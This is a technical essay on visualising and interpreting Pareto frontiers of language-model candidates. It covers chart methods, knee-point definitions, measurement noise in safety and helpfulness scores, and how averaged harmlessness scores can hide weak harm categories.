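A heat map is a table with colours in place of numbers, usually with a row for each candidate and a column for each objective. Brighter colours normally stand for higher scores. The cells don't overlap, which is an advantage over parallel coordinates. Gao and colleagues found that heat maps made it easier to see how the scores were distributed and to notice that one algorithm had produced many near-identical solutions.

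The order of the rows and columns creates the typical false impression. Similar rows form a block of colour that looks like a natural group when they are next to each other, but not when they are further apart. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* notes that this order is often arbitrary. Small differences are also hard to see, so M's 68 and D's 65 might look like the same shade, hiding the only case of dominance. With five candidates, the designer can print the score in each cell.

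### RadViz and level diagrams

Radial coordinate visualisation, or RadViz, places one anchor for each objective around a circle. Filipič and Tušar describe each candidate as connected to every anchor by a spring, which is stiffer when the candidate scores higher on that objective. The candidate is plotted where the forces balance, which is the average of the anchors' positions weighted by its scores.

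Only the ratios between the scores affect that average. M and D each have three equal scores, so both are at the centre, where a candidate with 100 on everything would also be. P is a seventh of the way from the centre to the edge, on the side opposite the capability anchor. A candidate that scored 10 on helpfulness and 0 on the other two would be at the helpfulness anchor and might look like a helpfulness specialist, although all five candidates dominate it.

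A three-dimensional version adds height to show each solution's distance from a flat surface through the most extreme solutions. With P, Q and R as the extremes, M would be about 3.5 points behind the surface and D about 8.7, so the two would no longer coincide. But Gao and colleagues report that readers still can't tell which solutions dominate which.

Level diagrams use a separate chart for each objective, with the original score on the horizontal axis and the candidate's distance to an ideal point on the vertical axis. The ideal point combines the best scores on all the objectives, so in the five-candidate example it could be 80, 80 and 80. Each candidate has the same height in every chart, which makes it easy to find from one chart to the next.

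That height looks like a measure of quality, but it can mislead. P, Q and R are each 30 points from the ideal because each falls short on only one objective. M is about 21 points away and D about 26, so the dominated D appears better than three candidates on the front. If the ideal is 100 on every objective instead, M is still closest, at about 55, but D is furthest away, at about 61, behind the other three at about 57. Adding up the shortfalls from the first ideal point, instead of measuring in a straight line, would change the ranking again, with P, Q and R 30 points away, M 36 and D 45.

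### Interactive decision maps

Interactive decision maps colour in the whole region of score combinations that at least one candidate equals or beats. If there is a fourth objective, it stays fixed at a value the user can change.

The solid colour can make it look as if a model exists at every point. The point at 75 for helpfulness, 60 for harmlessness and 50 for capability is inside the region only because P scores higher on the first two and the same on the third; none of the five models has those scores. The fixed objective is a more serious concern. If the map sets a minimum of 70 for low sycophancy, a model with 69 disappears, and the reader won't know it was close unless someone changes the setting.

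### Principal components and multidimensional scaling

No flat map can show dominance correctly for every set of candidates, as shown by the proof in the previous section, and many computed maps aren't designed to show it. For example, the first axis in principal component analysis is the direction in which the candidates' scores vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to the first in which they vary most.

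For the five candidates, the two new axes keep about 97% of the variation in the scores. The other 3% lies along the direction in which all three scores rise together. M and D differ only in that direction, so the chart puts them at the same point and hides the only true case of dominance. This can happen with other candidates near a front. They gain on one objective while losing on another, so they may differ least in overall level, and the analysis then drops that direction. Among models of very different sizes, overall level can instead vary the most. Ren and colleagues found that the main direction in their set was general capability.

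Multidimensional scaling starts from the distances between candidates and tries to reproduce them on the page. Sammon mapping, a similar method, moves the points around until the total mismatch is as small as possible. In the version that Filipič and Tušar describe, the mismatch is

S = sum over all pairs of (real distance − distance on the page)².

P, Q and R are all about 42 points apart, so they form a triangle with equal sides. M is equally far from all three, and so is D. But on a flat page, only the centre of the triangle is equally far from all three corners. The map must either put M and D in the same place or move at least one of them off centre, which would suggest that it resembles one of P, Q and R more than another.

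Directions on such a map also have no meaning. Rotating or reflecting the map leaves every distance the same, so a candidate's position at the top right doesn't make it better than one at the bottom left. Gao and colleagues make this point after comparing six methods on sets of roughly 90 to 280 solutions with up to 15 objectives. Multidimensional scaling let them tell a flat front from a curved one, but it failed on more complicated shapes, such as a front in several separate pieces. They conclude that no single method gives a full understanding of a set of solutions.

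### Filipič and Tušar's comparison

Filipič and Tušar judged such methods by drawing the same artificial fronts with each one and checking which properties were still visible. These are their ratings for four of the properties:

| Method | Dominance | Shape of front | Range of scores | Distribution of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter-plot matrix | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Parallel coordinates | partly | no | yes | partly |
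| Interactive decision maps | no | partly | yes | partly |
| RadViz | no | no | no | partly |
| Level diagrams | no | partly | yes | no |
| Prosections | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Sammon mapping | no | no | no | yes |

Prosections, which project one slice of the data at a time, do best on these four properties, but they get a "no" for handling more objectives. Parallel coordinates get a "yes" for handling more objectives and for simplicity, but they fail on handling large sets and showing several sets at once.

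The three fronts in the test each had four objectives and 500 solutions. One was part of a sphere with most solutions near the corners, one was flat with evenly spread solutions, and one had a sharp bend, called a knee. The tutorial explicitly leaves out charts for choosing among a few solutions, which are the charts a developer with a handful of candidates needs.

Some of the ratings would probably change with only five candidates. Li, Zhen and Yao point out that parallel coordinates can show dominance fully when the lines don't crowd one another. Five lines in different colours are few enough to avoid that. A scatter-plot matrix of five candidates also shows dominance, as the previous section explained. The poor ratings for showing the front's shape matter less too, because five points hardly form a shape. Having fewer candidates doesn't help RadViz, which puts M and D in the same place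 however many candidates the chart contains.

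## When does a bend in the frontier mark a good compromise?

Some frontier charts mark one candidate as the best compromise, usually at a knee, a bend in the front beyond which a small gain on one objective requires a large loss on another. The position of the knee depends on the scale of the axes and on which models are at the ends of the front, so it can move even when no model has changed. Marking the knee therefore only appears to spare the developer from choosing weights for the objectives.

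### The case for knees

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a model with increasingly strict safety training. These versions and their scores are invented and separate from P, Q, R, M and D.

| Harmful requests answered | Helpfulness | Helpfulness lost per percentage point of harmful answers avoided, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | – |
| 3% | 93 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 90 | 1.5 |
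| 0.3% | 84 | 8.6 |
| 0.1% | 70 | 70 |

All five are on the front, so dominance doesn't help the developer choose, but some of the trades are much better than others. Cutting harmful answers from 10% to 3% lowers helpfulness by two points, while cutting them from 0.3% to 0.1% lowers it by 14. It seems sensible to stop somewhere between 3% and 0.3%.

Branke, Deb and colleagues (2004) argue in *Finding knees in multi-objective optimization* that knees are the most interesting solutions on a front. Zhang, Tian and Jin (2015), in *A Knee Point-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization*, call them "naturally most preferred" when the user has stated no preferences. Showing people only the knees may also help them choose, because people choose worse when they face too many alternatives, according to Li, Nie and colleagues (2020) in *Knee Point Identification Based on Trade-Off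 Utility*. This matters less when there are five candidates than when there are hundreds.

The argument doesn't establish where the knee is. *The 'knee of a curve'* (1999) describes the knee in investment decisions as the point where further spending starts to bring diminishing returns, and warns that this intuitive idea can be ambiguous. In the table, each step gives up between five and eight times as much per percentage point gained as the one before, so there is no obvious place where a good trade turns into a bad one.

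Knees are an established tool in engineering, but it is unclear how often language model developers use them. Alignment researchers have other ways to summarise a frontier. *PARM* (2025) compares methods by hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between a front and a fixed reference point, and reports a 14.1% improvement over an earlier method. Hypervolume helps researchers compare whole fronts, whereas a knee marker points to a single model. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) plots a front for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as three two-axis charts, and shows how the model's answers change as the user changes the weights.

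### Three definitions of a knee

Das proposed a widely used definition in 1999. Draw a line between the best candidate on one objective and the best on the other, and the knee is the candidate furthest beyond that line. With three objectives, the line becomes a flat surface through the three best candidates. If both axes run from 0 to 1, with h for scaled helpfulness and s for scaled harmlessness, the distance is

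distance = (h + s − 1) / √2.

The knee is therefore the candidate with the highest total of scaled scores. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025), an engineering paper, uses this rule. It describes the knee as the point where the front curves most sharply but locates it by distance, which can give a different point.

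Suppose harmlessness is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests answered. Across the five invented candidates, helpfulness runs from 70 to 95 and harmlessness from 90 to 99.9, so the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 are h = (helpfulness − 70) / 25 and s = (harmlessness − 90) / 9.9.

| Candidate | h | s | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
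| 0.3% | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The knee is the 1% candidate.

Expected marginal utility, the measure that Branke, Deb and colleagues introduced in 2004, starts from the fact that nobody knows which weights the decision-maker would choose. It considers every weight λ between 0 and 1 and gives each candidate a weighted sum:

u(x, λ) = λh(x) + (1 − λ)s(x).

For each λ, only the winner gets any credit, equal to its lead over the runner-up. A candidate's expected marginal utility is its average credit:

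EMU(x) = ∫₀¹ max{0, u(x, λ) − highest u(y, λ) among the other candidates y} dλ.

This formula adapts the one in Branke (2008), *Consideration of Partial User Preferences in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, from scores where lower is better to scores where higher is better. Branke adds that a user with a rough preference can make some weights count more than others. When every weight counts equally, the 1% candidate again comes first with 0.013, ahead of the 3% candidate with 0.008.

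The third definition, by Rachmawati and Srinivasan, compares gains with losses directly. For two candidates x and y on the front,

T(x, y) = total scaled lead of x over y / total scaled lead of y over x.

A candidate's value is its lowest T against any other candidate. Compared with the 3% candidate, the 1% candidate is 0.20 ahead on harmlessness and 0.12 behind on helpfulness, so its T is 0.20 divided by 0.12, or about 1.7. Its T against every other candidate is higher, so its value is about 1.7. Every other candidate has a value below 1.

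With two objectives, this ratio and the distance rule always give the same overall winner. The candidate with the highest total of scaled scores gains more than it loses against every rival, so its ratios are all above 1, and each rival's ratio against it is below 1. But Rachmawati and Srinivasan count any local peak in the values as a knee, so a front can have several knees.

None of these definitions would select M in the original five-candidate example. M has an expected marginal utility of zero because no weights make it the winner, and it lies behind the flat surface through P, Q and R. Its trade-off ratio is 0.75, the lowest on the front, because it is 0.6 ahead of P on capability (after scaling) but 0.4 behind on each of the other two objectives. P, Q and R each have a ratio of 1. These definitions select points where the front bulges outwards, and M is in a dent, although a developer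 looking for a balanced model might well prefer it.

### How the knee moves when no model changes

Designers often plot small percentages on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold reduction takes up the same distance. The scaled harmlessness of the five invented candidates is then

s = (1 − log₁₀ of the percentage answered) / 2,

which gives 0, 0.26, 0.50, 0.76 and 1. The 1% candidate has a total of 0.80 + 0.50 = 1.30, and the 0.3% candidate has 0.56 + 0.76 = 1.32. The knee has moved to the 0.3% candidate.

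On this scale, expected marginal utility picks the 0.1% candidate, which is at the end of the front, not at a bend. When λ is close to 0, harmlessness has nearly all the weight, and the 0.1% candidate leads the runner-up by almost a quarter of the axis. An Elo axis would space the candidates in yet another way.

Adding a model can also move the knee. Return to the ordinary percentage scale and suppose the developer adds a nearly useless model that answers no harmful requests and scores 5 for helpfulness. Helpfulness now runs from 5 to 95 and harmlessness from 90 to 100. The totals for the two leading candidates are

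1% candidate: (90 − 5) / 90 + (99 − 90) / 10 = 0.944 + 0.900 = 1.844

0.3% candidate: (84 − 5) / 90 + (99.7 − 90) / 10 = 0.878 + 0.970 = 1.848

The 0.3% candidate becomes the knee because its six-point disadvantage in helpfulness now takes up less than 7% of the axis, down from 24%. The margin is tiny, and the knee would have stayed at 1% if the new model had scored 10 for helpfulness instead of 5. So the recommendation depends on the exact helpfulness score of a useless model that nobody would release.

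Removing a model can have the opposite effect. If the developer had never trained the 0.1% candidate, helpfulness would run from 84 to 95 and harmlessness from 90 to 99.7. The 3% candidate would score 0.818 + 0.722 = 1.540, and the 1% candidate 0.545 + 0.928 = 1.473. The 3% candidate would become the knee, and it answers three times as many harmful requests as the original knee.

These are the distances in all four cases:

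| Candidate | Original chart | Logarithmic scale | Near-useless model added | 0.1% candidate removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.443 | 0.128 | 0.479 | **0.382** |
| 1% | **0.501** | 0.212 | 0.597 | 0.335 |
| 0.3% | 0.382 | **0.227** | **0.599** | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.504 | – |

The 0.1% candidate can also be the knee. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so a designer who wants to include the near-useless model has to make up a small percentage for it. If the designer chooses 0.01%, the 0.1% candidate beats the 0.3% candidate, with a total of 1.389 against 1.385.

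The ordinary scale is easier to defend for calculating a knee, because equal distances on it represent equal numbers of harmful answers. On the logarithmic scale, a drop from 0.3% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 3% to 1%, although it prevents only a tenth as many harmful answers. The logarithmic scale is still useful for reading the chart, because the 0.3% and 0.1% candidates look almost level on the ordinary scale.

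### The weights behind a knee

A change of units alone doesn't move Das's knee. Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten rescales the candidates and the line between the end models together, so the same candidate remains furthest from it. The knee can move if different models are at the ends, or if the designer uses a nonlinear scale, such as a logarithmic one.

This happens because the distance rule is a weighted sum. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp, 2026) explains that the direction of the line, or of the flat surface, determines the weights. In the original chart, a point of harmlessness counts as much as 25 / 9.9, or about 2.5, points of helpfulness. At that weight, going from 3% to 1% is worthwhile, because it loses 1.5 points of helpfulness per percentage point, but going from 1% to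 0.3% is not, because it loses 8.6. Adding the near-useless model raises the weight to 90 / 10 = 9, which justifies the further step. Removing the 0.1% candidate instead lowers the weight to 11 / 9.7, or about 1.1, which justifies neither step.

A developer who uses a knee to avoid choosing weights still gets weights, set by whichever models are at the ends of the frontier. Branke makes a similar point about search algorithms, calling the scaling of objectives a "usually ignored form of user preference specification". Scaling each objective by its range assumes that the ranges are equally important. In the original chart, 25 points of helpfulness then matter as much as 9.9 percentage points of harmful answers, even if the developer disagrees.

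With three or more objectives, the weights can be negative. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp calculated a knee for a heating and ventilation problem with three costs to minimise. The weights were about −0.02, 0.97 and −0.01, so the calculation rewarded increases in two of the costs, and the resulting knee was a dominated point. Replacing the negative weights with zero would have given one of the extreme solutions rather than a compromise.

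To remedy this, they cut off the steepest and flattest parts of the front before choosing the ends. They excluded solutions where a gain on one scaled objective meant a loss roughly 20 times as large on another. Only 186 of the 1,520 points they had calculated remained, and the new knee was a balanced solution.

This helps with absurd extremes, but the knee still depends on which models the developer includes. With the same limit, the method discards the 0.1% candidate from the original set of five invented candidates, because it gives up 0.56 of the helpfulness axis for 0.02 of the harmlessness axis. The knee moves to the 3% candidate. If the set also includes the near-useless model, the method discards that model but keeps the 0.1% candidate, whose loss is a smaller share of the longer helpfulness axis, and the knee is the 1% candidate. A discarded model can still affect the result because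 the method scales the axes before it discards anything.

### Marking a region instead of a point

A designer can shade a knee region, the part of the front where the trade-offs are within stated limits. Branke describes a method in which users state the most they would give up of one objective for a unit of another. For example, the developer might decide that avoiding one percentage point of harmful answers is worth at least one point of helpfulness and at most ten. That rules out the 10% candidate, because moving to 3% loses only 0.3 points of helpfulness for each percentage point of harmful answers avoided. It also rules out the 0.1% candidate, because moving there from 0.3% loses 70 points per percentage point. The 3%, 1% and 0.3% candidates remain.

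This is less definite than a single marker, but colleagues can see the limits and argue about them. Adding the near-useless model would not change the region. But Branke warns that the method seems hard to extend beyond two objectives.

A bend highlighted on a two-axis chart can also result from leaving out a third axis. On the chart of helpfulness and harmlessness for P, Q and R, P looks like a sharp corner, about 21 points beyond the line from Q to R. When capability is added as a third axis, all three points lie on a flat surface and there is no bend.

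### When a knee is useful

A knee is more convincing if it stays in the same place under several reasonable scales and sets of models. If the 0.3% candidate scored 75 for helpfulness instead of 84, the 1% candidate would be the knee on both the ordinary and logarithmic scales. On the ordinary scale, it would remain the knee if the developer added the near-useless model or removed the 0.1% candidate. It would stop being the knee only on the logarithmic chart with an invented percentage for the near-useless model. The bend would also be sharper, because going from 1% to 0.3% would reduce helpfulness by about 21 points per percentage point, up from 8.6. People could then disagree widely about the value of harmlessness and still choose the 1% candidate.

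A knee can also be useful when the units correspond to real harms and benefits. Suppose helpfulness is the percentage of legitimate requests that a model completes, and 1,000 of every million requests are harmful. With the original scores, cutting the share of harmful requests answered from 3% to 1% prevents 20 harmful answers and loses about 30,000 helpful ones, or 1,500 for each harmful answer prevented. Going from 1% to 0.3% prevents seven more and loses about 60,000 helpful answers, or 8,600 for each. The 1% candidate is the best choice if one harmful answer is as bad as losing between 1,500 and 8,600 helpful ones. That range could be plausible for advice on cheating in an exam, but probably not for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon.

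Even when a knee is stable, the model there can be too dangerous to release. If every candidate answered ten times as many harmful requests, the percentages would be 100, 30, 10, 3 and 1. After scaling, the chart would look the same, but the model at the knee would answer 10% of harmful requests. To rule that model out, the developer needs a minimum level of harmlessness that doesn't depend on the other candidates.

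## How much of a plotted frontier is measurement noise?

Even twenty identical models would produce a frontier, because random errors in their scores would make some look better than others. The frontier would slope downwards, as any two-axis frontier does, because a model that scores lower than another on both axes is left off it. A downward slope is therefore no evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

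### Twenty identical models

Suppose the twenty models have equal true scores, and each measured score contains its own random error, with no ties. Sort the models by measured helpfulness, highest first. Only the k − 1 models above the k-th can dominate it, so it is on the front exactly when it has the highest harmlessness of the first k. Each of those k models is equally likely to have the highest, so the probability is 1/k. The average number on the front is

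1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 = 3.6.

With capability as a third objective, the k-th model is on the front if no model above it beats it on both harmlessness and capability. In other words, it must be on the two-objective front of the first k models. That front has Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k members on average, and each of the k models is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability is Hₖ/k. The average is now

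H₁/1 + H₂/2 + … + H₂₀/20 = 7.3.

For ten objectives, a lower limit on the average number of models on the front is easier to calculate than the exact value. One model beats another on a single objective half the time, and on all ten with probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each of the 20 models could dominate any of the other 19, so there are 380 possible cases of dominance, of which 380/1,024 = 0.37 occur on average. Each dominated model accounts for at least one case, so on average at most 0.37 models are dominated and at least 19.6 are on the front.

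| Identical models | Two objectives | Three objectives | Ten objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | at least 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 7.3 | at least 19.6 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 14.3 | at least 90.3 |

Being "on the Pareto frontier" means less with each added axis. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, show that for large sets of random points, dominance nearly disappears once the number of axes passes about 2 log₂ n, where n is the number of points. That is about nine axes for 20 models, and doubling the number of models adds two axes.

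The calculation uses only the order of the models on each axis, so the size of the errors doesn't matter. An error that affects every model equally, such as an unusually hard set of prompts, doesn't matter either. But the calculation assumes that errors on different axes are independent. If a chance run of refusals raises a model's harmlessness score and lowers its helpfulness score, more of the identical models will be on the front than the calculation predicts.

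In the five-candidate example, four candidates are on the front. If all five models were identical, measurement noise would still put an average of 3.3 of them there, so the count alone is weak evidence of real trade-offs. The gaps between scores of 80 and 50 are much better evidence, provided they are large compared with the measurement errors.

### The size of ordinary errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model succeeds on a share p of n questions, the standard error, or typical size of the error from that draw, is

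SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 80% on 400 prompts has a standard error of 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 3.9 points. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many prompts.

Errors of this size could hide the fact that M dominates D, the only case of dominance among the five candidates. Suppose the invented scores are the true percentages, and the developer measures each one with 400 prompts, using different prompts for each candidate. The measured difference between M and D on each objective then has a standard error of about 3.3 points, which is larger than the true gap of three points. M would come out ahead on any one objective about 82% of the time, but on all three only 54% of the time, so D would appear on the front in the other 46% of tests.

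Running both candidates on the same prompts can narrow the error of their difference. If the same prompts are hard for both, an unlucky draw lowers both scores together. Miller gives the formula

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

If the candidates' results had a correlation of 0.5, M would dominate D in 72% of tests. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many tests, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions is about the same as that of a single score. For two models scoring near 80% on the same 400 prompts, the margin of error on the difference would then be 3.9 points, down from 5.5 with separate prompts. Wang only used tests with correct answers, so this may not hold for refusals.

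Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise further. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using models that solve about half of them. Without pairing, two models must differ by about 11 points before the gap is statistically significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

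Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because doing so can change what the test measures. A model that refuses a request 60% of the time at its usual temperature might refuse it every time at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature also leaves some noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1.

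Published error bars are often too short. The usual formula assumes independent questions, but some tests include several questions about one passage or several phrasings of the same request. When Miller allowed for this on the reading test DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the 80% score on 400 prompts, its real margin of error would be between 6.5 and 9.8 points.

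### Differences between training runs

Training the same model again can change its scores, even with the same data and settings. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Randomness in how the model generated its answers also contributed to this gap, but the choice of requests didn't, because every copy got the same ones.

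Some axes are noisier than others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The largest difference between seeds was 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest and 2.3 points for the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test.

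A developer choosing between finished candidates can mostly ignore this variation, because it will release one particular model, which it can test directly. The variation matters for claims that one training method is better than another, which is why Plaut's averaging over seeds and judges was useful. It also matters if the developer retrains the chosen candidate before release.

### Rare failures

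The standard error formula breaks down for rare harms. If a candidate has no failures at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the error bar disappears, although the true failure rate may not be zero. A better limit is the failure rate p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

No failures in 3,000 trials therefore still allows a true rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful answers in every million such requests.

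Small differences in the number of failures also mean little. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05% would have no failures in about 22% of 3,000-trial tests and three or more in about 19%. If two copies of that model were tested, one could look perfect and the other flawed, and the one that looked flawed might drop off the frontier.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% seem equally likely at first, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44% after 520 prompts (the size of the safety test AdvBench) without a failure. One failure in the 520 would raise it to 61%. A test of this size is much more informative about common harms, since 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

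Kaur argues that no test of practical size is enough for the rarest harms, and that developers need methods that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. In one of Kaur's hypotheticals, a campaign of attacks succeeds against an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. All these figures assume roughly independent trials, so 3,000 rewordings of the same ten requests would provide much less evidence.

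### Why the best candidate does worse when tested again

A high score usually reflects both ability and luck. A developer who picks the highest score is partly picking the luckiest candidate, and that luck won't carry over to a new test. For N equally good candidates, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average overestimate of the winner as

σ × m_N,

where σ is the standard error of a score and m_N is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. This value is 1.16 for five candidates and 1.87 for twenty. With twenty identical models that each refuse 80% of harmful requests, tested on 400 prompts with independent errors, the winner would appear to refuse about 83.7%. If the candidates really differ, the overestimate is smaller. When real differences account for half of the variation in scores, it falls from 3.7 to 2.6 points.

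On a frontier, this problem is worst at the ends. If there are no ties, the candidates with the highest measured helpfulness and the highest measured harmlessness are always on the frontier. Each one's measured score on the objective it leads is probably higher than its true score. Das's rule uses these two candidates to locate the knee, so measurement noise can move the knee too.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and then scoring them on the other half. The gap between the leader's two scores averaged 2.4 points, and their correction reduced it to 0.7. On the full benchmarks, they estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, with the largest error on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

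On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Of the 173 models, they placed 13 in a leading group that the benchmark couldn't clearly rank. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) points out that models on the front in the data used to select them may not be on it in the test data. The simplest remedy is to choose candidates with one set of prompts and report their scores on another, though splitting a fixed number of prompts makes both sets of scores noisier.

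### Error bars and the probability of being on the front

A designer can draw error bars on both axes, which the best-known chart in *Constitutional AI* leaves off, or shade a region around each point. The bars need to be longer than usual if the reader relies on all of them at once. Five candidates with three scores each have 15 intervals, and if their errors are independent, at least one 95% interval will miss the true score 54% of the time. Shaded bands around a frontier have the same problem. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) states that its bands apply to each point on the horizontal axis separately, so they aren't guaranteed to contain the whole curve.

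Error bars also can't show how much two candidates' errors have in common. Two bars may overlap even though a paired comparison clearly separates the candidates. It is often more useful to report how frequently each candidate is on the front, using a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats.
2. Score every candidate on that same set and find the front.
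3. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often each candidate is on the front.

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recomputed their fronts on 10,000 resamples for versions of Qwen3-8B with shortened reasoning. One front plotted safety on HarmBench's 400 harmful prompts against reasoning length. Its two members were on the front in 91.2% and 99.8% of the resamples, but exactly the same front reappeared in only 30.8%. Other versions had narrowly missed the original front. One gave one fewer safe answer than a front member with shorter reasoning, and another averaged 505 tokens (pieces of text) compared with that member's 500. On the other three benchmarks, the exact front reappeared in 68% to 95% of resamples.

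These percentages include only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Zeng and colleagues used one answer per prompt, and their automatic judge disagreed with human reviewers on 50 of 513 sampled answers. The ordinary bootstrap can also be unreliable when candidates are nearly tied, so Xu and colleagues drew only 268 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks at a time.

If the five candidates were tested repeatedly with separate sets of 400 prompts, as before, P, Q and R would be on the front in almost every test, M in 99% and D in 46%. These percentages are more informative than a chart that marks D as dominated. But a high percentage means little when there are many objectives, because each of the twenty identical models would be on a ten-objective front at least 98% of the time.

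### Repeated runs and attainment functions

To compare training methods, researchers can repeat each method with different seeds and look at all the resulting fronts. Drawing them on top of one another soon becomes unreadable, as Filipič and Tušar show with ten runs and only two objectives. The empirical attainment function summarises them instead. For any pair of scores y, it gives the share of runs that reached that level:

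α(y) = (number of runs with a model at least as good as y on both objectives) / (number of runs).

*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) draws the boundary of the region that at least half of the runs reached, with a band between the boundaries for a quarter and three quarters of the runs. A narrow band means the method gives similar results each time.

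The middle boundary can look like a typical frontier without matching any run's results. Suppose three runs each produce one model, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (80, 60), (60, 80) and (70, 70). Two of the models score at least (70, 60) on both measures, and two score at least (60, 70), so those points are the corners of the boundary. No model sits at either corner, and each model dominates at least one of them.

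Attainment functions also take a lot of compute, because each run means training a new set of models. Running the 60-model RACO comparison five times would take 300 models. Watanabe limits the tool to two objectives because the results are hard to interpret with more, so a developer who also cares about capability would need a separate chart for each pair of objectives.

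## Which safety facts does a single harmlessness score leave out?

Two candidates can have the same harmlessness score even if one has no protection against one kind of harm. Suppose a developer tests two more invented candidates, E and G, on harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, self-harm and weapons. E refuses 80% of the requests in every category. G refuses 88.9% in nine categories but answers every request for help with weapons. Both refuse about 80% on average, so if they are equally helpful and capable, they appear at the same point on the chart.

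An average rules out such a gap only when it is very high. Suppose there are k equally weighted categories with an average of A. No category can score more than 100, so the lowest one could score as little as

kA − 100(k − 1),

or zero if that is negative. With ten categories, a model that averages 90 could still score zero in one of them, and a model that averages 95 could score 50. With 20 categories, even an average of 95 is compatible with a zero.

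### Categories of harm

Real models can be nearly as uneven as model G. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models against ten written safety policies, with 25 prompts for each. An AI judge marked every answer as a pass or a fail. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%, a gap of 34 points. The gap between categories was about twice as large, with the 20 models averaging 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation.

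The choice of categories therefore affects where models fall on the harmlessness axis. If Contreras had left out privacy and counted misinformation twice, the models would have gained about seven points on average without behaving any differently.

The low privacy score doesn't prove that the models were dangerous. The policy forbids content falsely attributed to real people, which might include a parody that many readers would accept. The misinformation prompts included questions about whether the Earth is flat and whether NASA staged the moon landing, and such well-known myths are probably easy for models to answer correctly. Contreras also used his own company's tool to write the prompts and judge the answers. A reader who has only the average can't raise these doubts, because they are about particular categories.

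### The severity of failures

A category score is itself an average. Contreras' policy on illegal activities covers both financial crime and terrorism, and helping with either counts as one failure. Giving medical advice without a disclaimer, which falls under a different policy, also counts as one failure and lowers a model's overall average by the same amount.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI measured severity separately when they tested a new kind of safety training. They explain that the older method, refusal training, teaches a model to judge the request and then either answer it fully or refuse. They gave OpenAI's o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

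Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the request. The model can give general information while leaving out dangerous details, or refuse and suggest something safer. During training, one reward model scores the answer's helpfulness and another its safety, both from 0 to 1, and the final reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety.

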